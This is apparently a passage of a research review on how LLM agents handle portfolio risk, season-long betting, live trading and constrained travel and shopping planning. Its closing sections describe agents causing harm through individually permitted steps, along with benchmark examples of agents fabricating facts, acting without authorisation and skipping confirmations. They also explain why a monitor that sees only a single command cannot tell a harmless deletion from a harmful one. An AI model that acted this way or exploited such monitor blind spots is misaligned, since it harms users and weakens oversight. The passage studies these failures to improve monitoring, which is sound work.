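A model can sometimes do well without using covariances because one asset is clearly the best choice. In a sample question, the correct answer is to put 99.9% in a fund of US Treasury bills. The low scores are hard to interpret too. Any answer the marking software couldn't read got zero, so some models may have struggled with the long table of figures rather than the concept.

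High scores therefore don't prove that a model can use covariances. Only the two DeepSeek models did better with covariances than without them, which is the best evidence of skill in these results. Their portfolios also had the least to gain from more equal weights. If this reflects skill, the models that clearly know how to use covariances also come closest to applying that knowledge in their portfolios. But the DeepSeek models may just have split their money fairly equally, which takes no knowledge of covariance. With an aggressive mandate, their portfolios had volatilities of 9.7% and 10.7%, close to the 9.4% of an equal split among all the assets. The other eight models' portfolios ranged from 11.6% to 18.3%.

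Qwen3.7-Max is a clearer example of a gap, though the gap may not involve covariance. It scored 0.95 on the harder exercise, so it could balance risk and return well among a few assets. Yet evening out the weights in its portfolios reduced their volatility by 18%.

### Better signals, similar portfolios

Zhao and colleagues tested how errors at one step affect the next by replacing the model's answer at that step with a reference answer and letting the model continue from there. They did this only for the balanced mandate.

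The reference for the early steps was a momentum rule that rated an asset a buy if its price had risen by more than 2% over the previous 60 trading days, and a sell if it had fallen by more than 2%. When the models received the reference outlook, their buy and sell signals matched the rule much better, and the score for that step rose by 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for the weights rose by only 0.017, and in 40 of 110 cases it fell. When the models received the reference signals directly, the score for the weights rose by 0.023 but fell in 39 cases.

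This fits the idea that good separate judgements don't add up to a good portfolio, but the scoring is open to question. Half the score for the weights depends on how closely they match a reference portfolio, which an optimiser chose for having the best ratio of return to risk over the previous 60 trading days. The reference held only 8 to 14 assets, with 24% to 72% of the money in the largest, while the models held 73 assets on average. The models diversified too much by this standard, although the comparison with evened-out weights suggests they diversified too little.

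There is also good reason not to copy the reference. The 98 assets form 4,753 pairs, and 60 days of prices are too few to estimate that many correlations reliably. An optimiser that uses these estimates will find combinations that looked safe over those 60 days partly by luck.

The other half of the score depends on how the money is divided among the six classes. Moving money from one share to another doesn't change this half, so it doesn't measure the concentration within classes.

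The reference steps helped more in the replayed crises, where the reference outlook raised the score for the weights by 0.09 and the reference signals raised it by 0.10. The finding that better signals barely matter therefore applies mainly to the calm market of 2024.

The conservative mandate allowed at most 40% in shares and cryptocurrencies combined and required at least 40% in bonds and cash. Zhao and colleagues included the mandate in the prompts for the outlook and the signals, but not in the step where the models chose the weights from their signals and the market data. Only two of the 110 conservative portfolios met both limits.

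An equal split among all 98 assets would also break both limits, with about 54% in shares and cryptocurrencies and 19% in bonds and cash. A model that started from a roughly equal split and adjusted it for each asset's signal could easily miss the limits. The isolation seems to come from the system's design, and adding the limits to the prompt that asks for the weights would be an easy way to test that.

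### Comparison with an equal split

Zhao and colleagues also compared the models' Sharpe ratios with those of an equal split among all the available assets. The models won in 65 of 120 comparisons, or 54%, but the results varied widely between periods:

| Period | Models' wins | Sharpe ratio of the equal split |
|---|---|---|
| August 2015 to February 2016 | 27 of 30 | −1.05 |
| February to May 2020 | 23 of 30 | −0.60 |
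| May to December 2022 | 0 of 30 | −0.54 |
| January to December 2024 | 15 of 30 | 0.71 |

The 120 comparisons are much weaker evidence than 120 independent trials would be. All the portfolios in a period faced the same market, so they tended to win or lose together. There were only four periods, and the researchers chose three of them because they were crises.

The Sharpe ratio can also wrongly favour riskier portfolios when returns are poor. If two portfolios both earn 10 percentage points less than a safe asset, one with 10% volatility has a ratio of −1 and one with 20% volatility has a ratio of −0.5. Of the models' 65 wins, 50 came in periods when the equal split had a negative ratio. Some of those wins were real, since the average model had a slightly positive ratio in 2020, but others may only reflect higher volatility.

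The equal split didn't have this problem in 2024. That year, 25 of the 30 combinations of model and mandate were more volatile than the equal split, including half of the conservative ones. Portfolios that differed more from the equal split tended to have better Sharpe ratios, but also higher volatility and larger losses along the way.

The equal split is a somewhat arbitrary benchmark. It puts 44% in shares and 10% in cryptocurrencies because the list contains 43 shares and 10 cryptocurrencies. Adding 50 more bonds to the list would have made the benchmark much safer and changed the test the models faced. Using the lowest-risk portfolio as the benchmark would not solve this, because in 2024 a minimum-variance portfolio had a volatility of only 1.3% but lost 0.8% of its value.

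### What a direct test would look like

Zhao and colleagues also ran six of their ten models on new prices for 12 trading days in July 2026. They reported how closely the models' decisions matched the references, but not how much less volatile the portfolios would have been if the weights had been evened out. So the live run can't show whether models still concentrate their holdings within classes when they have no memory of the prices. Xue's prices were from spring 2026, so memory is a less likely explanation there, but that experiment lasted only a week.

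Neither study covers the models released in autumn 2026. Zhao and colleagues found large differences between the ten models they tested, so it is risky to assume that newer ones behave the same way.

Neither study changed the correlations alone, which would be the most direct test. An experimenter could give a model two prompts with the same assets, volatilities and buy signals, but set the correlation between Nvidia and Broadcom to 0.8 in the first prompt and zero in the second. Both prompts would have to leave out the price history and the companies' names, so that the model couldn't work out the real correlation or recall it.

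A model that uses correlation should put less money in two stocks when they move together than when they don't. If its portfolio weights are the same in both cases, it isn't using the correlation table.

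## Season-long betting and live trading

A bettor builds a portfolio over months, whereas an investor can choose one all at once. Every stake comes out of the same pot, so money lost on a reckless bet in August isn't there for a good one in May. Grady and colleagues built KellyBench to test how agents handle this over a full football season.

### One bankroll for a whole season

KellyBench replays the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League, which had 120 matchdays. On each one, the agent sees the fixtures and the bookmakers' odds. It can bet on a home win, a draw or an away win, and on whether a match will have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. It also has decades of results and statistics, and it can write its own forecasting programs. The agent must place at least one bet per matchday, which can be as small as a penny.

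The score for a matchday is the natural logarithm of the closing bankroll divided by the opening one. Halving the bankroll scores −0.69 and doubling it scores +0.69, so doing both gives a total of zero and returns the bankroll to where it started. Losing everything scores negative infinity. For a single bet, the Kelly stake maximises the average score. But the score depends on the day's total result, so an agent that sizes each bet as if it were the only one isn't maximising its average score on the benchmark.

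Grady and colleagues ran five models five times each:

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs that lost everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six ended in ruin. Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking, but in nine runs the model placed bets without a principled way of sizing them. In seven runs, the model wrote code for the Kelly formula but never called it.

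In one Kimi run, a garbled command put 98% of the bankroll on Burnley against Luton. The bet was an accident, so it isn't evidence of how the model weighs risk, but a cap on bet size would have prevented it.

Some agents also failed to adjust their stakes to their remaining bankroll. One Gemini run calculated its stakes from a fixed £200, whatever its real balance. Another started with £220, staked a flat £10 each time and went bankrupt. A stake set at 5% of the bankroll shrinks after every loss, but a flat £10 takes up a growing share of a falling bankroll, reaching 20% when £50 is left.

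### Several bets on one match or one day

A log from Claude Opus 4.6 shows how an agent sized several bets on the same match. The season opened with Burnley at home to Manchester City, the reigning champions. Claude's program found three bets that looked profitable at the bookmakers' odds, and staked about a quarter of the Kelly amount on each:

| Bet | Program's probability | Payout per £1 staked | Stake |
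|---|---|---|---|
| Burnley win | 40.1% | £8.00 | £17 |
| Draw | 26.9% | £5.50 | £6 |
| Fewer than 2.5 goals | 49.5% | £2.20 | £5 |

The program calculated each stake separately, then printed the total, which was £28 or 12.7% of the bankroll. Claude didn't mention the total in its logged reasoning. City won 3–0 and all three bets lost.

Sizing the bets together would have increased Claude's loss here. Burnley couldn't both win and draw, so each bet partly insured the other. At the program's own probabilities, the best joint stakes are therefore larger than the separate ones, at 34% and 18% of the bankroll instead of 32% and 11%. A quarter of those joint stakes would have been £19 and £10. The loss came from the forecast, which gave Burnley a 40% chance when the odds implied at most 12.5%.

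Adding the third bet makes the calculation harder because many draws have few goals. The agent would have to estimate the chance of each combination, such as a draw with fewer than 2.5 goals, but the program's output didn't include those probabilities.

Bets on different matches also need to be sized together if the matches start at the same time. Suppose ten matches kick off together and each offers an even-money bet with a 55% chance of winning. An agent that applies the Kelly formula to each bet separately stakes 10% on each, which commits its whole bankroll and leaves a 1 in 2,900 chance that it loses all ten bets and goes bankrupt. The Kelly formula is meant to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth, which is minus infinity if there is any chance of bankruptcy. The best joint stake is about 9% on each match, which is only slightly lower because the matches are unrelated.

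One Gemini run placed 13 bets on the second matchday, totalling 38% of its bankroll, and never recovered. The league has 20 teams, so there are at most ten matches in a day, and some of those bets must have been on the same match.

Grady and colleagues don't describe any run that sized its bets on a match or a matchday together. But they didn't count failing to do so as a separate failure, and their summaries of the runs are too short to rule out that some runs did.

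Bets placed months apart can also be linked if they rely on the same mistake. Three teams had just been promoted from a lower division, and 22 of the 25 runs had no general way of handling them. If a program overrates one of them, such as Burnley, its bets on that team in September and February will tend to lose together. In one GLM-5 run, the agent recognised on the first matchday that Luton looked like a bargain only because the program had no data on it. The agent stopped betting on Luton but kept betting on the other two promoted teams.

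### Separating bad forecasts from bad stakes

Grady and colleagues think poor forecasts were the main reason for the losses, and that poor risk management often made them worse. They compared the models' probabilities with the bookmakers', using a penalty that is larger when a forecaster gives less probability to the actual outcome. On the bets they placed, all five models had a higher average penalty than the bookmakers, by 0.016 for GPT-5.4 and Claude, 0.054 for GLM-5, 0.068 for Gemini and 0.080 for Kimi. This order almost exactly matches the order of their returns.

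An agent whose forecasts are worse than the market's can't expect to profit from any staking rule, so its best choice is to bet pennies. One GPT-5.4 run did this on 60% of the matchdays, after finding that its program's forecasts were slightly worse than the odds.

Stake sizes still determine how much a bettor with poor forecasts loses. Suppose an agent places 200 bets at even money and wins only 95 of them because of the bookmaker's margin of about 5%. If it stakes 1% of its bankroll each time, it loses 10% over the season. At 5% it loses 53%, and at 10% it loses 87%. The same forecasts can produce almost the whole range of average returns in the table. This doesn't prove that stake sizes caused the differences between the models, since the models that lost most also forecast worst.

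The two problems also compound each other, because the Kelly formula sets a larger stake when the agent thinks it has a larger advantage. One Kimi run used three decades of Sheffield United's results to calculate a 233% advantage on the club, which was bottom of the league. A GLM-5 run that staked a quarter of the Kelly amount still went bankrupt by matchday 76.

Replaying every run's forecasts with one common staking rule would best separate the effect of forecasting from that of staking, but Grady and colleagues report no such test. They did give three runs of Claude Opus 4.6 an expert checklist of good practice, and the average loss fell to 0.7%. The checklist covered both forecasting and staking, so we can't tell which advice helped.

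A human specialist with a week to prepare made a 5.1% profit from only 39 bets. By the specialist's own probabilities, that strategy would lose money 38% of the time.

### A fresh $100 for every match

The KellyBench results include no models from after early 2026. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested some newer ones on all 104 matches of the tournament. Before each match, four models searched the web, gave probabilities for the result and could stake up to $100 of virtual money.

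| Model | Bets | Average stake | Return on money staked | Bets against the market's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $21 | −18.1% | 58% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 55 | $27 | +8.0% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $84 | +3.7% | 14% |
| Grok | 104 | $61 | +10.3% | 5% |

These returns are not comparable with KellyBench's, because every match came with its own $100. A loss never reduced the money available for the next match, so no agent could go bankrupt. The final result was the sum of the separate results, so an agent maximizing its average total could safely judge each match alone. These rules allowed Gemini's average stake of $84, but if it had drawn on a single $100 pot, one loss of that size would have left it with $16 for the rest of the tournament.

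The study is more useful for showing how differently models can act on similar forecasts. All four picked the same result as most likely in 92% of matches, and their accuracy differed by only three percentage points. Claude did worst mainly because it kept betting on draws and underdogs it rated as underpriced.

Betting $100 on the market's favourite every time would have returned 10%, but favourites won more often in this tournament than their odds implied. In a year with more upsets, Claude might have come out ahead.

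A Kelly stake depends on the bettor's edge, which is how far their probability exceeds the one implied by the odds, so a near-certain winner at fair odds gets no stake. Ding and colleagues call Grok's staking "Kelly-like" because it staked more when it was more confident, with a correlation of 0.85. The correlation between its stakes and its edge was only 0.13.

### Real money on six cryptocurrencies

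In autumn 2025, the research company Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a contest in which six models each traded $10,000 of real money. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* is Nof1's account of the contest, written before it ended. The models could bet on the prices of Bitcoin, Ether, XRP and three other cryptocurrencies rising or falling. They could also use leverage, which means holding positions larger than the money behind them. At 20 times leverage, $1,000 controls a $20,000 position, and a 5% loss on that position wipes out the $1,000.

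Nof1 published a log of Claude Sonnet 4.5's account from 20 October, when the account was worth $12,296. Claude held three positions, all of which would gain value if prices rose. Each had a stop-loss, a price at which the software would sell automatically.

| Position | Size | Multiple of the account | Loss if the price fell to the stop-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | $68,732 | 5.6 | $2,788 |
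| XRP | $12,654 | 1.0 | $1,357 |
| Ether | $9,834 | 0.8 | $425 |
| Total | $91,219 | 7.4 | $4,569 |

A general fall in cryptocurrency prices could have triggered all three stop-losses and cost Claude 37% of the account. In its written reasoning, Claude went through the positions one at a time, concluded that each trade was still valid, and never added them up or considered that they might fall together. It did check its remaining cash and gave the shortage as a reason not to open a fourth position.

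Claude knew that the coins were linked. It planned to sell XRP if Bitcoin fell below $105,000, because that would confirm a wider market fall. It used the link to decide when to sell XRP, but apparently not to decide how much to hold in total.

The contest's design also encouraged this. The account summary in the prompt listed the dollar risk of each position but not the total. During development, Nof1 had changed the prompt to encourage fewer, larger positions, because frequent small trades lost too much to fees. The agents could close a position but not reduce it, so Claude couldn't trim its Bitcoin holding to make room for Ether.

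Bitcoin reached Claude's target price, and the trade earned about $1,840 before fees, or 18% of the account's value when Claude bought. Anyone who judged the decision by its profit would call it excellent.

By the end of the contest, Claude had lost 42% of its starting money. The final balances, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, were:

| Model | Final balance |
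|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Qwen, the winner, consistently took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's. Like Claude, it usually held only one or two positions at a time, while some of the others held most or all of the six coins. Holding more coins may not have made those accounts much safer if the coins' prices moved closely together. Nof1's write-up doesn't include the correlations or each model's total exposure, so we can't tell which models took the most risk overall.

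### Live prices and simulated trades

Other live tests use current prices but simulate the trades. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Agent Market Arena, in which agents chose once a day whether to buy, sell or hold each of four assets: Bitcoin, Ether and the shares of Tesla and BioMarin. The agents didn't choose how much to stake, and the researchers scored each asset separately, so the results contain no information about leverage or concentration. Some of the agent systems include a risk manager that sets position limits, but this scoring can't show whether the limits help.

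Scoring each asset separately can also make an agent look better than it is. Over two months, one system modelled on a hedge fund gained 39.7% on Ether and 23.7% on BioMarin, far more than buying and holding them would have. It lost 29.2% on Tesla and 9.1% on Bitcoin. An equal split among the four would have returned 6.3% with the system and 14.8% with buying and holding. Qian and colleagues leave the interaction between assets to future work.

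*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 models each manage a whole portfolio for 50 trading days, dividing their money among 15 US stocks and cash. The allocations had to add up to 100%, which ruled out leverage. GPT-4o consistently concentrated on Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, while GPT-5 spread its money more widely. Yet GPT-4o's portfolio was slightly less volatile, at 10.4% a year against 10.6%. The names of a model's largest holdings are therefore a poor guide to its total risk, which also depends on the exact weights and how much cash it holds.

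Yu and colleagues also had a language model label the agents' stated reasons. The agents cited news most often, then past prices, and their own current holdings least. This fits the idea that agents neglect what they already own, but some of their reasoning did concern the whole portfolio. When GPT-4.1 increased its technology shares on one occasion, it said it was keeping other large companies for "stability and sector balance". All 21 agents lost money in a sharp market fall on 10 October, and most then moved money into cash, which lowers the risk of the whole portfolio.

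The same models also bet on Polymarket, where some questions were closely linked. One was whether Tether would become insolvent in 2025, and another was whether its digital currency, USDT, would lose its fixed value of one dollar. The first would very probably cause the second, so an agent that bet "no" on both would have made nearly the same bet twice. Yu and colleagues' main results don't show how much any agent had bet on both.

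HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) covers a newer experiment that again allowed leverage. Ten models traded currencies, a US share index and precious metals for six weeks from $100,000 accounts. Returns ranged from 9.9% for Qwen to −15.1% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek and Gemini used relatively high leverage and had larger falls during the six weeks, while GPT-5.4 kept its exposure low. A model that buys both euros and pounds with dollars is betting against the dollar twice, but HKU Business School doesn't break down the accounts in a way that shows such overlaps.

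Brokerages such as Robinhood have also started offering services that let agents trade for ordinary customers, according to *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, from the finance newsletter harbourfrontquant. An agent that manages one brokerage account may not have information about the rest of the customer's finances. It could buy shares in the customer's employer, which would make the customer's salary and some of their investments depend on the same company.

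### What one live run can establish

In KellyBench's replayed season, GPT-5.4 noted that it already knew the score of Burnley's match against Manchester City, but it still followed its forecasting program. Live tests prevent models from knowing results in advance.

A few weeks of profits and losses are very weak evidence of skill. A trader with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1, which is a very good long-run record, would have about a 59% chance of being ahead of a safe investment after 17 days, roughly the length of Alpha Arena, compared with about 50% for a trader with no skill. The skilled trader's chance would take four years to reach 98%. Nof1 acknowledged that the contest was too short to establish which model trades best, and found that the rankings changed from run to run.

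The result of a full season can depend on one bet. GPT-5.4's best KellyBench run gained 34.1%, helped by a winning bet of about 8% of its bankroll that paid out ten times the stake. If that bet had lost and everything else had gone the same way, the run would have ended about 28% down. Grady and colleagues repeated the season with the same matches, which shows how much an agent's choices vary, but an unusual season would affect every run.

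Claude's Alpha Arena log is proof that an agent can build up linked positions worth 7.4 times its account without mentioning the total, but it isn't enough to estimate how often this happens. Claude decided to keep its Bitcoin position 443 times in a row, but those decisions were hardly independent.

We can also use the log to calculate the effect of a limit on Claude's total exposure. If the software had capped it at three times the account and scaled down every position equally, hitting all three stop-losses would have cost 15% of the account instead of 37%. But this calculation holds everything else fixed, and we can't rerun a live market to find out how Claude would have traded under the cap.

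## Planning and tool-use benchmarks

Researchers can ask an agent to plan the same trip repeatedly, which they can't do with a live market, and have software check whether each plan breaks a rule. Travel and shopping make good tests because they combine many small requirements with a shared budget.

### A trip that costs $40 too much

A local constraint, such as "the hotel must accept dogs", applies to a single choice, so an agent can check it by looking at that choice alone. A global constraint, such as "the whole trip must cost at most $900", is a coupling constraint that covers the entire plan.

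Suppose an agent plans a long weekend under both of these rules. It finds a convenient flight for $340, three nights in a dog-friendly hotel for $390 ($130 a night), and meals and museum tickets for $210. Every price is normal for the city, but the total is $940, which is $40 over budget.

Checking each item separately wouldn't help, because no single item is wrong. The agent has to change an earlier choice, which may affect others. A hotel at $115 a night would bring the total down to $895. But if that hotel is further out and adds $12 a day in bus fares for three days, the total is $931, which is still too high.

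The agent could avoid the problem by dividing the budget in advance, with $320 for the flight, $370 for the hotel and $210 for everything else. Any trip within these limits costs at most $900, so the agent can safely judge each purchase alone. But the agent would reject some trips that are within budget, such as one with a $350 flight, a $330 hotel and $210 for everything else, which costs $890.

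### From TravelPlanner to DeepPlanning

TravelPlanner, which Xie and colleagues released in 2024, was an early benchmark of this kind. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) describes TravelPlanner's 13 constraints, eight of them common sense and five "hard" requirements. The constraints include staying within the budget, following the hotel's room rules and not repeating the same choices. A plan must satisfy all 13 to pass.

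ReAct is a standard agent loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. An agent using it passed 2.1% of the time on requests with at least five simultaneous constraints, while a system that divided the planning among several agents passed 36.8%. *HiMAP-Travel* attributes the difficulty to rules that span several days, because an early choice can make every later option unworkable.

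*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets more detailed tasks. In the travel tasks, the agent uses nine tools to look up trains, flights, hotels and attractions, then writes a minute-by-minute schedule with itemised costs. Software runs 21 checks on the plan, grouped into eight areas such as opening hours, travel times and accurate costs. It separately checks whether the plan meets the user's personal requests, such as a flight that leaves after 7 a.m.

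In the shopping tasks, the agent fills a cart and chooses coupons. Choosing the cheapest version of each item doesn't always produce the cheapest cart. Suppose a coupon takes $40 off orders of $300 or more, and the cheapest suitable items cost $290 in total. Replacing one of them with a version that costs $15 more raises the total to $305, which the coupon reduces to $265. An agent that minimised each price separately would pay $25 too much.

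Qwen's *DeepPlanning* leaderboard, from the Alibaba team that built the benchmark, gives these results from March 2026:

| Model | Common-sense areas passed | Trips that met all personal requests | Fully correct trips | Correct products | Fully correct carts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.1% | 80.3% | 61.5% | 85.3% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.5% | 83.3% | 35.0% | 88.4% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 83.6% | 79.9% | 26.3% | 82.4% | 48.9% |
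| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.3% | 70.9% | 22.7% | 83.7% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.1% | 57.7% | 5.9% | 86.9% | 61.6% |

The leaderboard has no results for models released since then, which may well do better. Some of the original failures may also have been due to flaws in the benchmark. When Qwen corrected wrong answers and changed several shopping tasks, GPT-5.2's share of fully correct carts rose from 54.2% to 61.4%.

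Neither TravelPlanner nor DeepPlanning gives separate scores for local and global constraints. TravelPlanner's hard requirements include both an individual hotel's rules and the total budget. DeepPlanning's common-sense score includes both one museum's opening hours and the cost of the whole trip.

### Separate slips or a failure to combine

GPT-5.2 passed nearly nine in ten common-sense areas but got everything right in only about a third of trips. Zhang and colleagues take gaps like this as a sign that agents struggle to turn individually correct actions into a coherent plan, but occasional, unrelated mistakes would also produce a gap.

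If GPT-5.2 had an independent 88.5% chance of passing each of the eight areas and an 83.3% chance of meeting the personal requests, it would get everything right in 31% of trips (0.885⁸ × 0.833). It actually did so in 35%. Its low score is therefore about what independent errors would produce, without any special difficulty in combining decisions.

The same calculation predicts 24% for Claude Opus 4.6, which got 61.5% of trips fully right. Its mistakes were concentrated in fewer trips. When it got a trip wrong, it failed an average of 2.9 of the eight areas, compared with 1.4 for GPT-5.2. This could happen if one bad decision spoiled several parts of a plan, or if some runs ended without a usable plan.

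Pass rates also fall as constraints are added, even if the constraints are unrelated. An agent that satisfies each one 95% of the time would satisfy all of them 81% of the time with four constraints, 51% with 13 and 34% with 21. Zhang and colleagues found that scores fell as trips grew from two days to seven, and that agents got fewer carts right when the tasks had more rules linking the items. Longer trips also require more searching, so the decline in trip scores has several possible causes.

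To show that global constraints are especially hard, researchers would need to add one global constraint to one copy of a task and one local constraint to another, then compare the results. Andrews and Sarkar did something similar with forecasts when they tightened the links between questions without changing the number of questions.

A separate budget score is more informative because it covers only one rule, so small error rates can't multiply. In *TravelEval* (2026), language models' plans met the budget less than 40% of the time. The rate was 38.26% for GPT-4o and 31.10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model overall, while two baseline methods reached 62.73% and 92.17%. The models seemed to allocate money more carefully as the budget got tighter, so they may be able to plan around a total but give it too little attention when it seems generous.

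*WorldTravel* (2026) tests plans whose parts depend heavily on one another. Its 150 tasks, set in five European cities, average more than 15 linked constraints each.

| Planner | Plans that worked | Constraints broken |
|---|---|---|
| People (30 tasks) | 77.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 21.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.7% | 32.9% |

If GPT-5.2's violations had been spread randomly across 15 constraints per task, only about 2% of its plans would have worked. The actual share was much higher, which suggests that violations tended to occur together, as they would if one late arrival spoiled several later bookings. GPT-5.2's weakness was in finding workable plans, since those that worked scored 85.3% for quality, about the same as people's plans at 84.8%.

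The strongest models can handle some shared constraints well. In *DualWorldBench* (2026), agents plan deliveries with different priorities and deadlines. In the hardest text-based setting, where new deliveries appear while the agent is working, proprietary models earned 82.1% as much reward as an offline planner that used dynamic programming, a conventional optimisation method. Open-source models earned only 23.8% as much as the planner. *DualWorldBench* concludes that the main difficulty is considering all the priorities and deadlines together and replanning as tasks arrive, more than understanding each constraint.

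### Adding up, adding wrongly and going back

An agent that exceeds a budget may never have added up the costs, may have added them wrongly, or may have known the total and failed to revise the plan. Each problem needs a different fix. For example, a calculator would prevent addition errors but wouldn't help an agent that ignores the total.

Zhang and colleagues examined 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5. Global errors were the most common, with 101 in the 80 travel runs and 52 in the 60 shopping runs (a single run could contain several). This category includes overlapping activities, repeated restaurants and missed coupon combinations, so the counts don't show how often the agent mishandled a total.

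Failure to add up costs is an unlikely explanation for overspending in DeepPlanning's travel tasks, because the agent has to end its plan with a budget summary. A sample plan lists 613 yuan for transport, 882 for the hotel, 1,338 for meals and 90 for tickets, and correctly gives the total as 2,923. But the summary comes after the schedule, so an agent that first calculates the total there has already made every choice and has to revise earlier ones if the total is too high.

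Some totals could be wrong even if the addition is right. Zhang and colleagues describe agents that found a price of 100 yuan and later recorded it as 150. Other agents didn't look up the travel time between two places. An agent could fail to gather or keep information in these ways even if it was trying to consider the plan as a whole.

There is better evidence that agents fail to go back and revise. *HyperMCTS* (2026) compared ReAct with six methods that give an agent more chances to reconsider or explore alternatives. All six raised the average share of fully correct DeepPlanning answers for each of the three models tested. A further method, which searches possible plans in a more structured way, raised Qwen3.6-27B's share of fully correct trips from 10.4% to 33.8%. The model stayed the same, so it was capable of better plans than it first produced. But these methods also use more computation,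 and some of the improvement may come from extra searching or more attempts.

Revising a plan to fix one constraint can break others. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) added a step to revise TravelPlanner plans that considered only the budget:

| Measure | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that met all hard constraints | 50% | 60% |
| Individual common-sense constraints met | 88.9% | 81.1% |
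| Plans that met all common-sense constraints | 35% | 35% |
| Plans that met every constraint | 25% | 35% |

The revision fixed enough budgets to raise the final pass rate, but it also caused more common-sense violations. The share of plans that met every common-sense constraint didn't change, so most of the new violations must have been in plans that already had one. In a separate test, where the revision covered all the constraints, the final pass rate rose from 20% to 45%. The larger gain fits the idea that an agent should revise a plan as a whole, although the two tests started from different pass rates.

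More reasoning before answering usually helps too. On Qwen's leaderboard, GPT-5.2 got 0.4% of trips fully right with reasoning turned off and 35.0% on its high setting. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 6.7% to 22.7%. But Qwen3.5-Plus did slightly better without reasoning (26.3%) than with it (25.0%).

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. *HGM-Dual* (Paul, Quan and colleagues, 2026) left a model unchanged and used another agent to rewrite its prompts, tools and workflow, partly by targeting the constraints it broke most often. Fully correct trips rose from 25.0% to 64.4%, and fully correct carts from 50.8% to 66.7%. The travel score that gives credit for partly correct plans rose much less, from 76.5 to 87.8 out of 100, as can happen when fixing a few common errors makes many otherwise sound plans fully correct.

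None of these experiments directly separates the three explanations for a broken budget. A simple test would be to save the agent's working record and then ask the agent for the total cost of its plan. A wrong answer would point to bad addition or misremembered prices. If the answer was right but the total appeared nowhere in the record, the agent probably hadn't added up the costs before being asked. If the record contained the correct total, the agent had failed to act on it.

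### Permitted steps that add up to harm

A travel plan that goes over budget is usually easy to correct before anyone books it, but an agent that uses tools can cause harm while it works, even if every step it takes is permitted.

Suppose an agent has to free up disk space. In the morning, it shrinks the photos in a backup folder, which seems harmless because the full-size originals are still on the main drive. In the afternoon, it deletes the originals, which also seems harmless because there is a backup. The full-size photos are now gone, although nobody intended this and neither step broke a rule.

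The agent would have used the same delete command if the backup had been intact. A monitor that receives only that command, with no record of what happened in the morning, can't distinguish the two cases, so it must either block a harmless deletion or allow a harmful one.

Combining data can cause a similar problem. In a country of 60 million people, about 2,000 typically share any given full date of birth. In a town of 40,000, only one or two do. An agent that takes a patient's date of birth from one file and their town from another may identify somebody who could not be identified from either file alone.

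Permissions can also build up. An agent might get access to payroll files for one task and permission to email outside suppliers for another. Each request is reasonable on its own, but an agent with both permissions could reveal everyone's salary by attaching the wrong file.

### What the safety benchmarks label

Several benchmarks test whether a model can recognise a risk from the record of an agent's actions. They measure how good the model is as a monitor, not how often agents cause harm.

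Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, studied failures that happen without an attacker. They collected 596 records with an average length of 24 steps. Most of the risky records were synthetic: the researchers took a safe record and introduced one to three failures. The labels identify each risky step and the type of rule it broke:

- doing something the user didn't authorise;
- relying on a tool or permission the agent doesn't have;
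- making a factual claim without evidence;
- skipping a necessary check or confirmation;
- losing track of what has already happened.

In one example, the agent fails to look up a hotel's address and makes one up. In another, it submits a bank transfer without confirming the recipient. A monitor has to read earlier steps to recognise some of these failures, since the transfer itself doesn't show whether the agent confirmed the recipient. But the labels always require at least one wrong step, and it isn't clear which step that would be in the example of the deleted photos.

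*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) labels whole records instead. It has 1,000 records, 497 of them unsafe, with an average of nine turns. Each unsafe record also has labels for the source of the risk, how the agent failed and the resulting harm. The benchmark includes both attacks and accidental failures. In some records the risk is delayed, so that an earlier part establishes something that looks harmless, such as a permission, and a later step depends on it. Of the three benchmarks, *ATBench* comes closest to covering harm from permitted steps.

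Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) built *TraceSafe* by taking successful records and making one targeted change to each. The changes cover 12 types of risk, including attacks and ordinary faults such as a missing currency unit or an outdated payment tool. Each record is cut off at the change, so the monitor has to recognise the problem before any consequences appear. Because each record contains only one change, the benchmark doesn't test for harm that builds up over several individually sound steps.

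### Catching a risk before it does damage

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best model at recognising HINTBench's risky records. The published scores imply that it caught 350 of the 400 synthetic risky records and cleared 103 of the 136 safe ones. Its overall accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 93.1% for trained people. A monitor that labelled every record risky would have been 74.6% accurate.

Finding the risky step was much harder. Wang and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of risky steps a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Claude scored 59 out of 100 and people scored 90. When they also had to name which of five types of rule the agent had broken, Claude scored 46 and people scored 82. The marking was fairly generous, because an answer counted if it was within three steps of the right one. In a record of 24 steps, a randomly chosen step would be that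 close to a given risky step about 27% of the time.

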